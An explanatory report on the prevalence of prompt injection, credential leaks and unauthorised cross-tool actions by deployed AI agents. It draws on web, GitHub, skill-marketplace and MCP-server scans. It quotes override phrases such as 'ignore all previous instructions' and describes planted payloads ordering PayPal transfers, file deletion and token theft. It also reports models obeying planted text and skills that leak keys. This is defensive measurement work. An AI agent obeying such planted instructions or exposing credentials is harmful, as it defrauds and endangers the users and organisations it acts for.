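# How often deployed AI agents suffer prompt injection, credential leaks and unauthorised actions across tools

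## What counts as a failure, and out of how many

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to open web pages, answer email, run commands on a computer or pay a bill. An agent can go wrong in more ways than a chatbot because it acts by itself, while a chatbot's mistakes stay on the screen until a person acts on them. An outsider can redirect the agent by hiding instructions in a page or a message (prompt injection). The agent can expose a password or key (credential leakage). It can also use access it was given for one purpose to do something nobody authorised. Researchers have demonstrated all of these failures in laboratories, but it is much harder to establish how often they happen in deployed agents. Much of the difficulty lies in deciding what to count as a failure and what total to divide by.

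### Agents, tools and add-ons

NIST, the US standards institute, describes an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. The model only produces text. When that text is a tool call, which names a function and the values to pass to it, the scaffolding runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The model then picks the next step. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cooking assistant that searches a recipe database, asks the user to choose a dish, checks the pantry and orders what is missing.

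*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call as any request through the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit information. Looking up an address changes nothing, but it counts as a tool call just as emptying a bank account does. A failure rate per tool call will therefore look small for any agent that makes many lookups.

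Many tools connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. According to the specification, applications must get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but the protocol itself cannot enforce this.

A skill is an installable package that gives an agent a new ability. In the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic developed and released as an open standard, a skill is a folder with a file of written instructions and often scripts. The agent loads only each skill's name and description at the start, and reads the full instructions when a task matches the skill. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* that many agent frameworks run skills directly on the user's machine, with every privilege of the program that hosts them. Those privileges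 usually include access to the files where people keep their credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that open an account, database or cloud service.

### Why text can take over an agent

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by guaranteeing that the database never interprets a visitor's input as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in 2025 for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have an equivalent. A model receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and any documents it has fetched as one run of text, and predicts what comes next. Nothing in that process separates instructions from data. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score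 a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, the model receives the request and the hidden text as parts of the same input.

Developers do tag the parts of a model's input to show which text comes from the user and which from a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much such tags affect a model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a classifier on the resulting activations, so that it could learn only the effect of the tag. When they then tagged text in the style of the model's own reasoning as the user's, the classifier still gave an average probability of 85% that the text was the model's reasoning, which shows that the style had overridden the tag.

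The same team ran 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The chance that an agent follows planted instructions thus depends heavily on their wording, and a single percentage for the model doesn't show that variation.

### Four failures that overlap

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. It is indirect when the text is in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Some benchmarks define it more loosely, as any data that contains a prompt. Siu and colleagues object to this because a user may ask an agent to work through the to-do list in an email, and then the agent should follow the email's instructions. They count an indirect injection only where the agent followed instructions from an unauthorised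 source and the resulting action did not serve the user's task. The choice of definition can change a count enormously, because a hidden instruction that every agent ignores is an injection under the loose definition but not under the strict one. Here, "planted instructions" means the text itself, and an "exposure" is an occasion on which an agent reads it, whether or not the agent obeys.

Credential leakage is the exposure of a password, key or token to anyone or anything that did not need it for the task. This is close to the definition Chen and colleagues use for skills. It is broad, so a key written to a log file has leaked even if no attacker opens the file. Data exfiltration is sending private data to a place its owner did not authorise.

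In a cross-tool authorisation failure, an agent uses access held through one tool to do something, through that tool or another, that its user or the data's owner did not authorise. Authentication establishes who is making a request and authorisation determines whether they may make it, so an agent can pass every identity check and still lack permission. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a case between servers called "token passthrough", in which an MCP server accepts an access token without checking that the token was issued for it. The server then forwards the token to another service, which may trust the request as if it had already been vetted.

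These failures are hard to count from logs. As Siu and colleagues stress, the same command to delete the same file can be routine cleanup or sabotage, depending on who wanted it and why, and a list of tool calls seldom records either.

One event can also fall into all four categories. Suppose planted instructions lead an agent to search a mailbox, find an access key and send it to a stranger. That is an injection, a leak, an exfiltration and an unauthorised use of the mailbox, so adding up the four categories counts it four times.

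Of the three failures, only prompt injection needs an attacker. Chen and colleagues found 520 skills that leaked credentials, of which careless developers wrote 437 and malicious ones wrote 83. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises a list from the security organisation OWASP, which includes agents that misuse a tool because a prompt was ambiguous and agents that unintentionally reuse or leak credentials. NIST also has a separate category for models that nobody has compromised but whose own behaviour still threatens a system's confidentiality or integrity.

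### The confused deputy

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone induces to use its own authority on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case. Customers of the computer company Tymshare translated their code with a compiler that had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, which destroyed the billing records.

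No single part had malfunctioned. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, but no way to specify which to use for each file. Hardy proposed using a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A customer without permission to write to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give the compiler.

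An agent with a mailbox and a payment tool is in much the same position as the compiler. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Agents can also misuse one another's permissions. In a case described in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent that lacks a permission asks one that has it to act on its behalf, and the second agent mistakes the request for a legitimate order. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, because no known fix separates the two sources of authority inside a prompt. Anyone counting failures by searching for blocked or forbidden requests would have missed the compiler's damaging write to the billing file, because that write was permitted.

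### One invented case in five stages

A hypothetical retailer has a support agent with a mailbox, access to customer records and a refund tool. Over a year, 500,000 emails arrive. A spam filter removes 100,000, and the agent handles each of the other 400,000 in a separate session, meaning one piece of work from start to finish. Some of the emails look like complaints about a late parcel but contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to refund $90 to a new card. All the numbers are made up.

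| Stage | Count | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted | 600 emails | 500,000 emails that arrive | 0.12% |
| Instructions read | 400 exposures | 400,000 sessions | 0.1% |
| Instructions followed | 40 attempted refunds | 400 exposures | 10% |
| Action carried out | 10 refunds paid | 40 attempted refunds | 25% |
| Harm done | 6 refunds never recovered | 10 refunds paid | 60% |

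The count falls at each stage for a different reason. The spam filter stops 200 of the planted emails. The model ignores most of the planted instructions it reads. Controls outside the model, such as a rule that a person must approve any refund to a new card, can stop an action even after the model has followed a planted instruction. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists such controls in Google's products, including user confirmation and rules on which tools an agent may chain together. Finally, the bank recovers some of the money.

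The retailer could truthfully report a figure of 0.12%, 10% or 60%. For the rate at which unauthorised refunds happen in use, it has to multiply:

events per session = exposures per session × chance that the agent follows the instructions × chance that the action goes through

With the invented numbers, this is 0.001 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.000025, or one unauthorised refund in 40,000 sessions, which matches the ten in the table. Multiplying by 0.6 gives the rate of unauthorised refunds that cost the retailer money.

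The formula holds only if all its factors describe the same agent facing the same attacks. A success rate that experts measured with their best attacks should not be multiplied by the number of crude emails in a real inbox. The formula also leaves out accidents, which need a separate term. If an agent misreads an honest complaint and refunds the wrong customer, there was no exposure to an attack, so the formula gives an expected count of zero for such events.

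### Prevalence, incidence and conditional probability

Writing on agent security tends to conflate quantities that epidemiologists name separately. One of these is prevalence, the share of a population that has a condition at a given time. Oregon State University's *Measures of Disease Frequency* notes that everyone in the numerator is also in the denominator. Chen and colleagues give a prevalence when they report that 520 of 17,022 sampled skills, or 3.1%, leak credentials. The figure doesn't measure how often anyone runs those skills, so a leaking skill with a million users counts the same as one with none.

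Incidence is the number of new events per unit of time or use. In a worked example from the public health teaching site HealthKnowledge, three people fall ill over a combined 18 years of observation, which makes 0.167 cases per person-year. For agents, sessions or tool calls can replace person-years. EUPATI's *Incidence*, a lesson on medical statistics, explains that nobody can interpret a 2% risk of death from open-heart surgery without knowing whether the figure covers a day, a week or longer. The statement "five per cent of companies had an agent incident" also lacks a time period.

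Controlled tests usually report an attack success rate, the conditional probability that an attack succeeds once an attacker has attempted it. In NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the unit is a scenario in which the agent always meets the attack, so the result doesn't measure how often agents meet attacks in the world. The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. NIST's testers tried five malicious tasks on a model from October 2024, now long out of date, and succeeded 57% of the time on average. When they allowed 25 tries at each task, the average rose to 80%. If every task had the same 57% chance on each independent try, 25 tries would almost always have succeeded. The average evidently mixed tasks that nearly always worked with others that hardly ever did.

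The word "vulnerability" is also ambiguous. *Ontological Analysis and Redesign of Risk Modeling in ArchiMate* (2018), a study of risk terminology, records two definitions: a weakness that an attacker can use, and the probability that an asset will fail to resist. Counting weaknesses across a population gives a prevalence, but the probability of failing to resist is conditional on an attack.

A single paper can contain both kinds of figure. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found planted instructions on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, about eight per million. In separate trials they had models summarise such pages, and the models followed the planted instructions in at most 8% of cases. Multiplying the two rates would give an incidence only if agents picked web pages at random and the trials resembled what agents do on those pages,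 and neither is likely. Estimating incidence requires the number of exposures per session, which published figures rarely include.

### What "deployed" includes

An agent counts as deployed when customers use it as a product or a company uses it for real work, which matches NIST's distinction between external and internal deployment. A small pilot that answers real customers' mail qualifies, but demonstrations and evaluations do not, even if the evaluations use realistic simulated inboxes. A researcher who hijacks a commercial assistant from a test account has found a real weakness in a deployed product, but the hijack does not count as an event in ordinary use because the researcher arranged the exposure. Skills and MCP servers on a public marketplace are components that someone might deploy. Until someone installs them in a working agent, their flaws count only towards the share of components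 with flaws. The number of installations is a separate figure, which a marketplace scan may not record.

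## Scans of the public web for planted instructions

Planting instructions is the easiest stage of an attack to count, because researchers can download a large part of the public web and search it for text addressed to AI models without needing any company's logs. The most complete count for web pages comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who released their study in spring 2026 and revised it in November.

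### From search phrases to a rate

The team searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month. This sample covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is a single named site, such as blog.example.com). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore all previous instructions", and found 27,860 matches. An article about prompt injection can contain the same phrases as an attack, so they checked the matches by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

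That gives about 8 affected pages per million URLs and 11 affected hosts per million hosts. The affected hosts averaged 34 pages each, because a site owner who puts an instruction in a footer or a server setting plants it on every page. For example, instructions to cite the page as a source appeared on 541 pages but only two hosts. One site owner editing a template can therefore change the page rate noticeably with little effect on the host rate.

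The team also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines that index servers connected to the internet, which raised the totals to 15,387 injections, 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. Common Crawl supplied 83% of the pages but only 14% of the hosts, because Censys and Shodan added little more than one page per host. For instance, an instruction in a header named X-LLM appeared on 1,018 pages across 1,017 hosts. Most of those hosts must have come from Censys or Shodan, since Common Crawl yielded only 285.

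The additional finds from Censys and Shodan are useful as examples but not for calculating a rate. The researchers searched both for the same phrases, so every server they retrieved contained one, and they have no count of servers without one. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, put the web rate at roughly 13 injections per million pages. They divided the injections from all three sources by the Common Crawl URLs alone. With only the Common Crawl finds, the rate is 10 injections, or 8 affected pages, per million URLs.

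### Mostly disruption, protection and promotion

The researchers grouped similar planted prompts from all three sources and labelled each group by purpose. A prompt could get several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Purpose | Injections | Share of 15,387 |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model or spoil its output | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 27% |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 20% |
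| Override instructions, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 0.1% |

Khodayari and colleagues class the disruptive prompts as offensive, but 8,469 of the 8,894 are only requests for garbage output, such as the word "cabbage" printed five million times. Many of these seem to be aimed at companies that collect web pages to train models. A typical example is a request for random numbers, followed by a statement that anyone who trains on the site gives up their intellectual property.

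Far fewer prompts aim at theft or damage. The team counted 157 that contain destructive commands, such as deleting a database or all of a computer's files, and 13 that try to extract information. Four of those 13 ask for secrets such as access keys, and the other nine ask for the model's system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. These 170 prompts make up 1.1% of the total and appear on at most 151 pages. Even if all 151 pages had come from Common Crawl, that would be one page in eight million. Some of the prompts do not seem serious, such as one that asks for a copy of the model's prompt data and a limerick about cheese.

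Promotion is more common. The team found 1,040 prompts that promote content or products, 502 that demand a positive review and 48 that favour a job candidate. These prompts can harm people who rely on an AI's advice by misleading them, even if the agent leaks nothing and takes no unauthorised action.

Site owners appear to have planted most of the injections themselves, since 78.4% were in a site's own content. Another 20.1% were in third-party content on hosting platforms, and 1.4% came from user interactions. Instructions that an outsider planted in someone else's trusted page would normally fall into one of the two smaller groups.

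### Hidden from people and sometimes from agents

About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers never display, such as comments in a page's code, metadata and HTTP headers, which are lines a server sends before the page. In January 2026, the researchers loaded the pages containing the other injections to check what a visitor would see. Site owners had hidden another 18% of the injections with styling, often by making the text the same colour as the background. Only 236, or 1.5%, were visible. The rest had disappeared or were on pages that would not load.

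Hiding text from people can sometimes hide it from agents too. Half of all the injections were in HTTP headers, which reach a model only if the agent's browsing tool passes them on. An agent may therefore visit many of the affected pages without ever being exposed to the planted text.

Much of the injected text was old. The team checked whether earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive already contained an injection.

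| Time before October 2025 | Archived copies found | Copies with an injection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 66% |

These figures give the age of text still online in October 2025. They leave out anything that site owners planted and removed before then, so they do not mean that new planted text has a 66% chance of lasting a year. The January check found that about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements had gone, which suggests that some planted text disappears faster. Still, a single snapshot consists largely of text that has been there for months, so its count does not measure the number of new attacks.

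### How 13 models responded

The researchers then tested whether models follow the planted text. They chose 100 distinct prompts, took one page containing each, and asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed the planted instructions in 4.2% of trials, large open models in 1.2%, and medium-sized models in 0.6%. The closed models, OpenAI's since-superseded GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed them in five of 800 trials, also 0.6%.

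Models followed 3.9% of the instructions when they received the page as plain text, but only 1.1% when they received its HTML code. The researchers' explanation is that the code contains clues that a passage was hidden, and converting the page to plain text removes them. Errors also explain some of the difference. The code is much longer than the plain text, and 20% of the HTML trials failed because the page exceeded the model's input limit, but the researchers still counted those trials in the total. Leaving out the errors raises the small models' overall rate from 4.2% to 5.0%.

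In six trials, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it, in one case by switching to German.

Khodayari and colleagues don't count any of these results as a compromise of an agent. The models had a single task and no tools, so the worst possible outcome was a bad summary. A working agent also has a system prompt, limits on its tools and longer tasks, any of which could make it more or less likely to follow a planted instruction. The trials could not show whether an agent would carry an instruction from a page into its later actions.

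The sample also doesn't represent the typical affected page, because each distinct prompt had the same chance of selection even though some wordings are far more common than others. The most common template alone accounts for 3,504 injections on 2,722 pages.

### Google, Unit 42 and Forcepoint

In April 2026, Google published a scan of Common Crawl that filtered results in three stages. Its researchers first searched for common phrases such as "if you are an AI". Google's Gemini model then classified the intent of each suspicious passage and checked whether it belonged to the surrounding text. Finally, people reviewed the results. Most unfiltered detections were harmless, typically research papers and blog posts about prompt injection.

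The researchers found pranks, requests to add helpful context to AI summaries, attempts to promote businesses, and text meant to keep agents away. One page was designed to lure AI readers to another page that would never finish loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and others to make agents delete the files on a user's machine. Google judged most of these to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and found no significant number of attacks using more advanced methods from published research. The Khodayari study also found a low share of theft and damage.

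Google also repeated its scan on several snapshots and reported a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the counts or the sizes of the two snapshots. A rise from 25 cases to 33 could easily be chance, while a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 would be much less likely to be. Some of the rise could also come from searching more pages. The November revision of the Khodayari study can't be used to check the rise because it still relies on the October 2025 snapshot.

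Two security companies have published examples without saying how many pages they searched. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, uses telemetry from its parent company, Palo Alto Networks. It describes 12 cases briefly and another, a scam advertisement for "military glasses", in more detail. The advertisement's page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad-checking agent.

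Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages that the security company Forcepoint found in April 2026 by searching for four phrases. One page contains an instruction for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another contains an instruction to delete what looks like a backup directory. A third has a request for a secret API key, but also an instruction not to reveal "the flag", which is what players hunt for in hacking contests, so the page may belong to a puzzle. On another page, a blogger asks for AI summaries to credit him and repeat the word "cows".

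These collections overlap, so they can't be added together. The page with the $5,000 instruction is on both companies' lists, and the "cabbage" prompt appears in both Unit 42's cases and the Khodayari data. The mix of intents and delivery methods also depends on how each team found its pages. Data destruction accounts for 14.2% of the intents in Unit 42's data, while destructive commands make up 1% of the injections in the Khodayari study. Visible text accounts for 37.8% of Unit 42's delivery methods, compared with 1.5% of the Khodayari injections. Because Unit 42 publishes percentages without the number of pages behind them, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from what its products are built to catch.

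Both companies say attackers have already "weaponized" prompt injection on the web, and Sewani reads the reuse of wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling. In the Khodayari study, 54 templates account for 95% of injections, but the researchers saw no evidence of coordination, and people also copy jokes and anti-scraping notices from one another. Injections are still rare, at eight pages per million, though Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the web is "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents. The article adds that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

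### What the web scans miss

A phrase search finds only the wordings on its list, so it can miss attacks in other languages, in code or in unfamiliar words. It also can't read instructions inside an image. A site can show planted text only to visitors identified as AI agents, so an ordinary crawler receives a clean page. For these reasons Khodayari and colleagues call their result a lower bound. Competent attackers are the most likely to avoid stock phrases, so the missed cases may well be more dangerous than the ones the team found.

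Common Crawl leaves out sites that require a login or refuse crawlers, including most social media. Google acknowledges that people have seen injections on social media and has left them for a separate study. Common Crawl also lacks email, private chats and shared documents, which make up most of what an agent handles when it sorts a mailbox or answers customers.

Other gaps make the estimate too high as a measure of how often an agent meets planted text. The Khodayari team found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular domains and the highest concentration on those ranked between 100,000 and one million. An agent that mostly visits well-known sites should therefore meet fewer affected pages than a random sample of URLs would suggest. However, job-listing and shopping sites had elevated rates even among popular domains.

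*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, by Chang, Bao and colleagues, reports that agents that search a collection of documents for relevant passages rarely retrieve ordinary planted text in response to natural queries. An attacker can get around this by adding a fragment designed to match the search, but most people who plant a joke in a footer presumably don't do this. So 8 per million could undercount planted pages and still overstate the rate of exposure per page read.

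### Code repositories and CVs

Planted text is much more likely to reach an agent on GitHub, where developers store code and discuss changes to it. Many projects run agents that read each new "issue" (a bug report or request) as soon as someone opens it, and anyone with an account can open one. Nakibly and Babo examined 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments. About two thirds came from a complete crawl of new issues and proposed changes from June to September 2026, and the rest from an archive that covers only part of GitHub's activity.

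The researchers first ran their own phrase search, checking one month of data for 3,721 phrases. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false alarms. Some of these were ordinary English, and many came from people discussing prompt injection. The researchers then searched instead for text that GitHub hides from human readers but that agents receive in full. This method doesn't depend on wording, but it misses visible instructions.

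Hidden text was common and mostly innocent. It appeared in 4.9 million items. Two rounds of classification by language models narrowed these to 13,141. In 7,890 of them, all the hidden text came from forms GitHub had filled in automatically. People reviewed the remaining 5,251 and confirmed 2,281 cases of text addressed to AI, or 16 per million items scanned.

Only 43 of the 2,281 were attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Two thirds were notes that projects had written to coordinate their own agents, which would not count as injection under Siu and colleagues' strict definition. The rest set the style of AI-written text or restricted what agents could do.

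The second classifier labelled 1,019 of the reviewed items as attacks, but manual reviewers confirmed only 32 of them. They also found 11 attacks that the classifier had labelled as something else, bringing the total to 43. The classifier's count was about 24 times that total.

The attacks on GitHub were also more purposeful than most planted text on the web. Nineteen were meant to steal secrets such as access tokens, 16 to make an agent act for the attacker's benefit, and eight to forge an agent's verdict. One, in a Google project, looked like a routine bug report but contained hidden instructions for the agent that checks for duplicate reports. They told the agent to copy an access token, in disguised form, to a place where a later step could leak it.

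Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted projects from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, so the average rate understates the risk to prominent projects that use agents openly. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove an exploit works. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline on five models, one small model carried out 19% of them.

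The trend on GitHub is a reason for caution about Google's 32%. Between June and September, the rate of hidden text addressed to AI rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new items. Most of that growth came from projects that coordinate their own agents, not from attacks. There were 15 attacks in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September, and one account filed 11 of the June attacks in a single day.

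The researchers also checked the README files, or project introductions, of two million popular repositories. They found text addressed to AI in 107 files and attacks in four. Two of those attacks were copies of the other two.

| What researchers searched | Total searched | Any planted text, per million | Aimed at theft or harm, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Khodayari and colleagues) | 1.2 billion URLs | 8 | at most 0.13 |
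| GitHub issues, code changes and comments (Nakibly and Babo) | 142.7 million items | 16 | 0.3 |
| GitHub README files (Nakibly and Babo) | 2 million repositories | 54 | 2 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The web team searched for phrases, while the GitHub team searched for hidden text. The last column covers destructive commands and data theft for the web scan, but any attack on someone else's agent for the GitHub scan.

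Injections are far more common in résumés than in any of these. Nakibly and Babo cite a study of résumé screening that found them in about 1% of résumés, or 10,000 per million. Job applicants have an obvious motive and good reason to expect that a model will read their résumé, whereas the owner of an obscure web page can't count on an agent visiting. An agent that screens applications may therefore encounter injections every day, while one that browses popular websites may not encounter any for months.

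## Scans of agent add-ons for exposed credentials

An agent can expose a key without reading planted text if the software that connects it to its tools is flawed. Many skills and MCP servers are public, so researchers can download thousands of them and look for code that mishandles credentials. They report faults in 3% to 26% of add-ons. The rates differ mainly because the teams collected different add-ons, counted different faults and checked their findings with different amounts of care.

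### From 170,226 skills to 520

The 3.1% figure from Chen and colleagues is the most thoroughly checked. They started from all 170,226 current and past skills on the marketplace SkillsMP as of February 12, 2026. Because they planned to run the skills as well as read them, they drew a random 10% sample of 17,022.

They first searched the sample for words and formats that suggest a credential, such as "token" or the opening characters of an OpenAI key. About half of the skills, 8,679, had a match. Many matches were harmless, such as a sentence telling users they need an API key. The researchers kept a match in the written instructions only if nearby text mentioned sending or storing the credential, or resembled a prompt injection or a scam. They kept a match in the code only if the credential went into a command that prints, saves or transmits data. These filters left 3,156 skills.

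The team ran each of these in an isolated sandbox, using a Claude Code agent and traceably marked fake credentials. Each skill had three ordinary runs and three attack runs, in which the content it processed contained a planted instruction, such as a web page telling the agent to output the API key. A skill went on to manual review if it showed signs of leakage in at least two ordinary runs or at least one attack run. Three researchers then compared the behaviour of the remaining 1,427 skills with their documentation.

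| Runs with signs of leakage | Skills | Careless | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack runs, and at most one ordinary run | 237 | 237 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack runs and at least two ordinary runs | 91 | 19 | 72 | 0 |
| At least two ordinary runs, no attack runs | 1,099 | 181 | 11 | 907 |
| Total | 1,427 | 437 | 83 | 907 |

The 907 harmless skills sent a credential somewhere, but their documentation declared it and the task required it.

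Of the 437 careless skills, 237 leaked mainly under attack, so the danger they pose depends on how often agents encounter planted instructions. Excluding them from the 520 affected skills leaves 283 that leaked repeatedly in ordinary use, or 1.7% of the sample. The paper also reports that 466 of the 520 leak "during normal execution". That figure is hard to reconcile with the table unless it includes skills that leaked in a single ordinary run or only after a planted instruction.

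A random sample allows an estimate for the whole marketplace. With 520 affected skills out of 17,022, the 95% confidence interval is:

3.05% ± 1.96 × √(0.0305 × 0.9695 / 17,022) = 2.8% to 3.3%

This implies about 5,200 affected skills on SkillsMP, give or take 400. That interval covers only sampling error, not skills the filters missed. The code analysis followed a credential only within a single function, and only in Python and JavaScript. Skills that waited more than two minutes before misbehaving would also have gone undetected. The true share under the team's own definition is therefore probably higher.

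### How a printed key reaches the model

The most common fault is a print command left over from debugging. Developers often have a script print a key or token to check that a login worked. In most programs, only the person running the program sees this output, but an agent framework adds whatever a script prints to the model's input. If the developer publishes the skill without deleting the print command, each user's own key goes into the model's input. Someone who can talk to the agent, or plant text where the agent will read it, can then ask for the key in plain language.

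One skill for Google Workspace printed both an access token and the refresh token used to obtain new ones. Chen and colleagues confirmed the leak in their sandbox with a planted instruction. They found that 352 of the 437 carelessly written skills, or 2.1% of the whole sample, exposed credentials through printed or similar output.

Under the definition used here, a key has leaked once it is in the model's input, because the model does not need it. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the key has also left the user's machine. A stranger gets the key only if the agent repeats it somewhere the stranger can read.

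Hard-coded credentials, which a developer writes directly into a skill's files, leak when the skill is published, whether or not anyone installs it. The researchers found them in 107 skills, or 0.6% of the sample, which implies about 1,070 across the marketplace. These keys typically belong to the developer. In 72% of the hard-coded cases, the project's history mentioned an AI coding tool, and the researchers suggest that such tools spread the practice. They give no matching share for skills without hard-coded keys, so the 72% may only reflect how common AI coding tools are in skill development.

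After the team reported its findings, developers fixed 91.6% of the hard-coded cases, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are copies of a project kept under other people's accounts. Deleting a key from the original doesn't remove it from the forks, so the owner has to cancel the key itself. Malicious code spreads the same way. The researchers traced one harmful payload to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names. Searching for the reported skill's name found only four remaining forks.

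### Leaks in MCP servers

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, looked for similar faults in 10,655 MCP servers from GitHub and seven registries. They used CodeQL, which turns source code into a searchable database, to trace whether secrets or personal data could travel from where the program obtains them to a log, a screen, a tool's result or an outgoing request. They did not run the servers. They found such risks in 1,317 of them (12.4%).

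Most of these cases again involve printing and logging. The code printed or logged a secret such as a password or token in 1,110 servers, and personal data such as an email address in 628. The code itself contained secrets in 293 servers. A server can have more than one of these problems, so the numbers overlap.

The definition is looser than the one for skills. One of the team's examples is a server that puts a Brave Search key in a web request's header, which is the normal way to send such a key to the service that issued it. Chen and colleagues' reviewers would presumably have classed that as harmless. The looser definition has little effect on the total, however, because the rules for data flowing into requests and tool results flagged at most 53 servers, and removing them all would lower the rate only to 11.9%.

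To check the detector, the researchers reviewed 200 flagged servers by hand and confirmed 192. They report no false negatives, but they could not have found any in this sample because it included only servers the detector had flagged. The rate varied by source, from 8.8% in the Glama AI registry to 18.1% in MCP.io.

### Why 3%, 12% and 26% can all be right

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest of the three figures. Of 31,132 skills collected from the marketplaces SkillsMP and skills.rest in December 2025, it flagged 26.1% as having at least one "vulnerability". The term covered 14 patterns, including hidden instructions, scripts that gather keys, excessive permissions, and failure to specify which version of an outside software package to install. Leaving the version unspecified is poor practice because a later release could be malicious, but it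 does not by itself expose a credential.

About half of the flagged skills, or 12.8% of all skills, had only low-severity faults of this kind. Another 8.1% had medium-severity patterns, which could reflect either carelessness or an attack, and 5.2% had high-severity ones. The researchers advise readers to treat the flags, which cover 26.1% of all skills, as patterns that deserve review.

Their detector combined a rule-based search with language models. In a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, it flagged 60, 52 of them correctly, and missed 11 of the 63 flawed skills. Allowing for such errors and for variation in the models' results between runs, the team estimates that the true share of flawed skills is between 23% and 30%.

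| Study | Add-ons | What counts | How the team checked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 skills | A credential exposed without need | Ran suspicious skills, then reviewed them by hand | 3.1% |
| Yan and colleagues | 10,655 MCP servers | A secret or personal data that can reach an output | Analysed code, then reviewed 200 flagged servers by hand | 12.4% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 skills | Any of 14 risky patterns | Analysed code and text with rules and language models | 26.1% |

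The two skill studies can both be right about the same marketplace, because a skill whose only fault is an unspecified package version counts towards the 26.1% but not the 3.1%.

Definitions explain less of the gap between skills and MCP servers, since both teams counted hard-coded secrets and found them in 0.6% of skills and 2.7% of servers. Roughly 2% of skills and 10% of servers exposed credentials by printing or logging them. One likely reason for the gap is that every MCP server is a program, while many skills contain no code that could print anything. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' collection, 88.5% of skills had only written instructions after the team removed duplicate and irrelevant scripts.

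The reported rate also depends on how thoroughly a team checks its suspicions. After reading the files, Chen and colleagues had 3,156 suspicious skills, or 18.5% of their sample. Running the skills cut the share to 8.4%, and manual review cut it to 3.1%. A scan that only analyses code is therefore likely to produce a higher figure, even for the same packages.

### Malicious skills

Liu, Wang and colleagues wrote that their high-severity patterns, found in 5.2% of skills, strongly suggest malicious intent. A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a team with several of the same members, tested that idea on the same two marketplaces in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They found suspicious patterns in 4,287 of 98,380 skills and ran those 4,287 in a sandbox with fake credentials. Of these, 762 behaved in ways that warranted review, and two researchers confirmed 157 as malicious. That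 is 0.16% of all the skills scanned, about a thirtieth of the earlier 5.2%. Most of the other 605 skills reviewed were legitimate tools with security functions, such as password managers and software for testing a network's defences.

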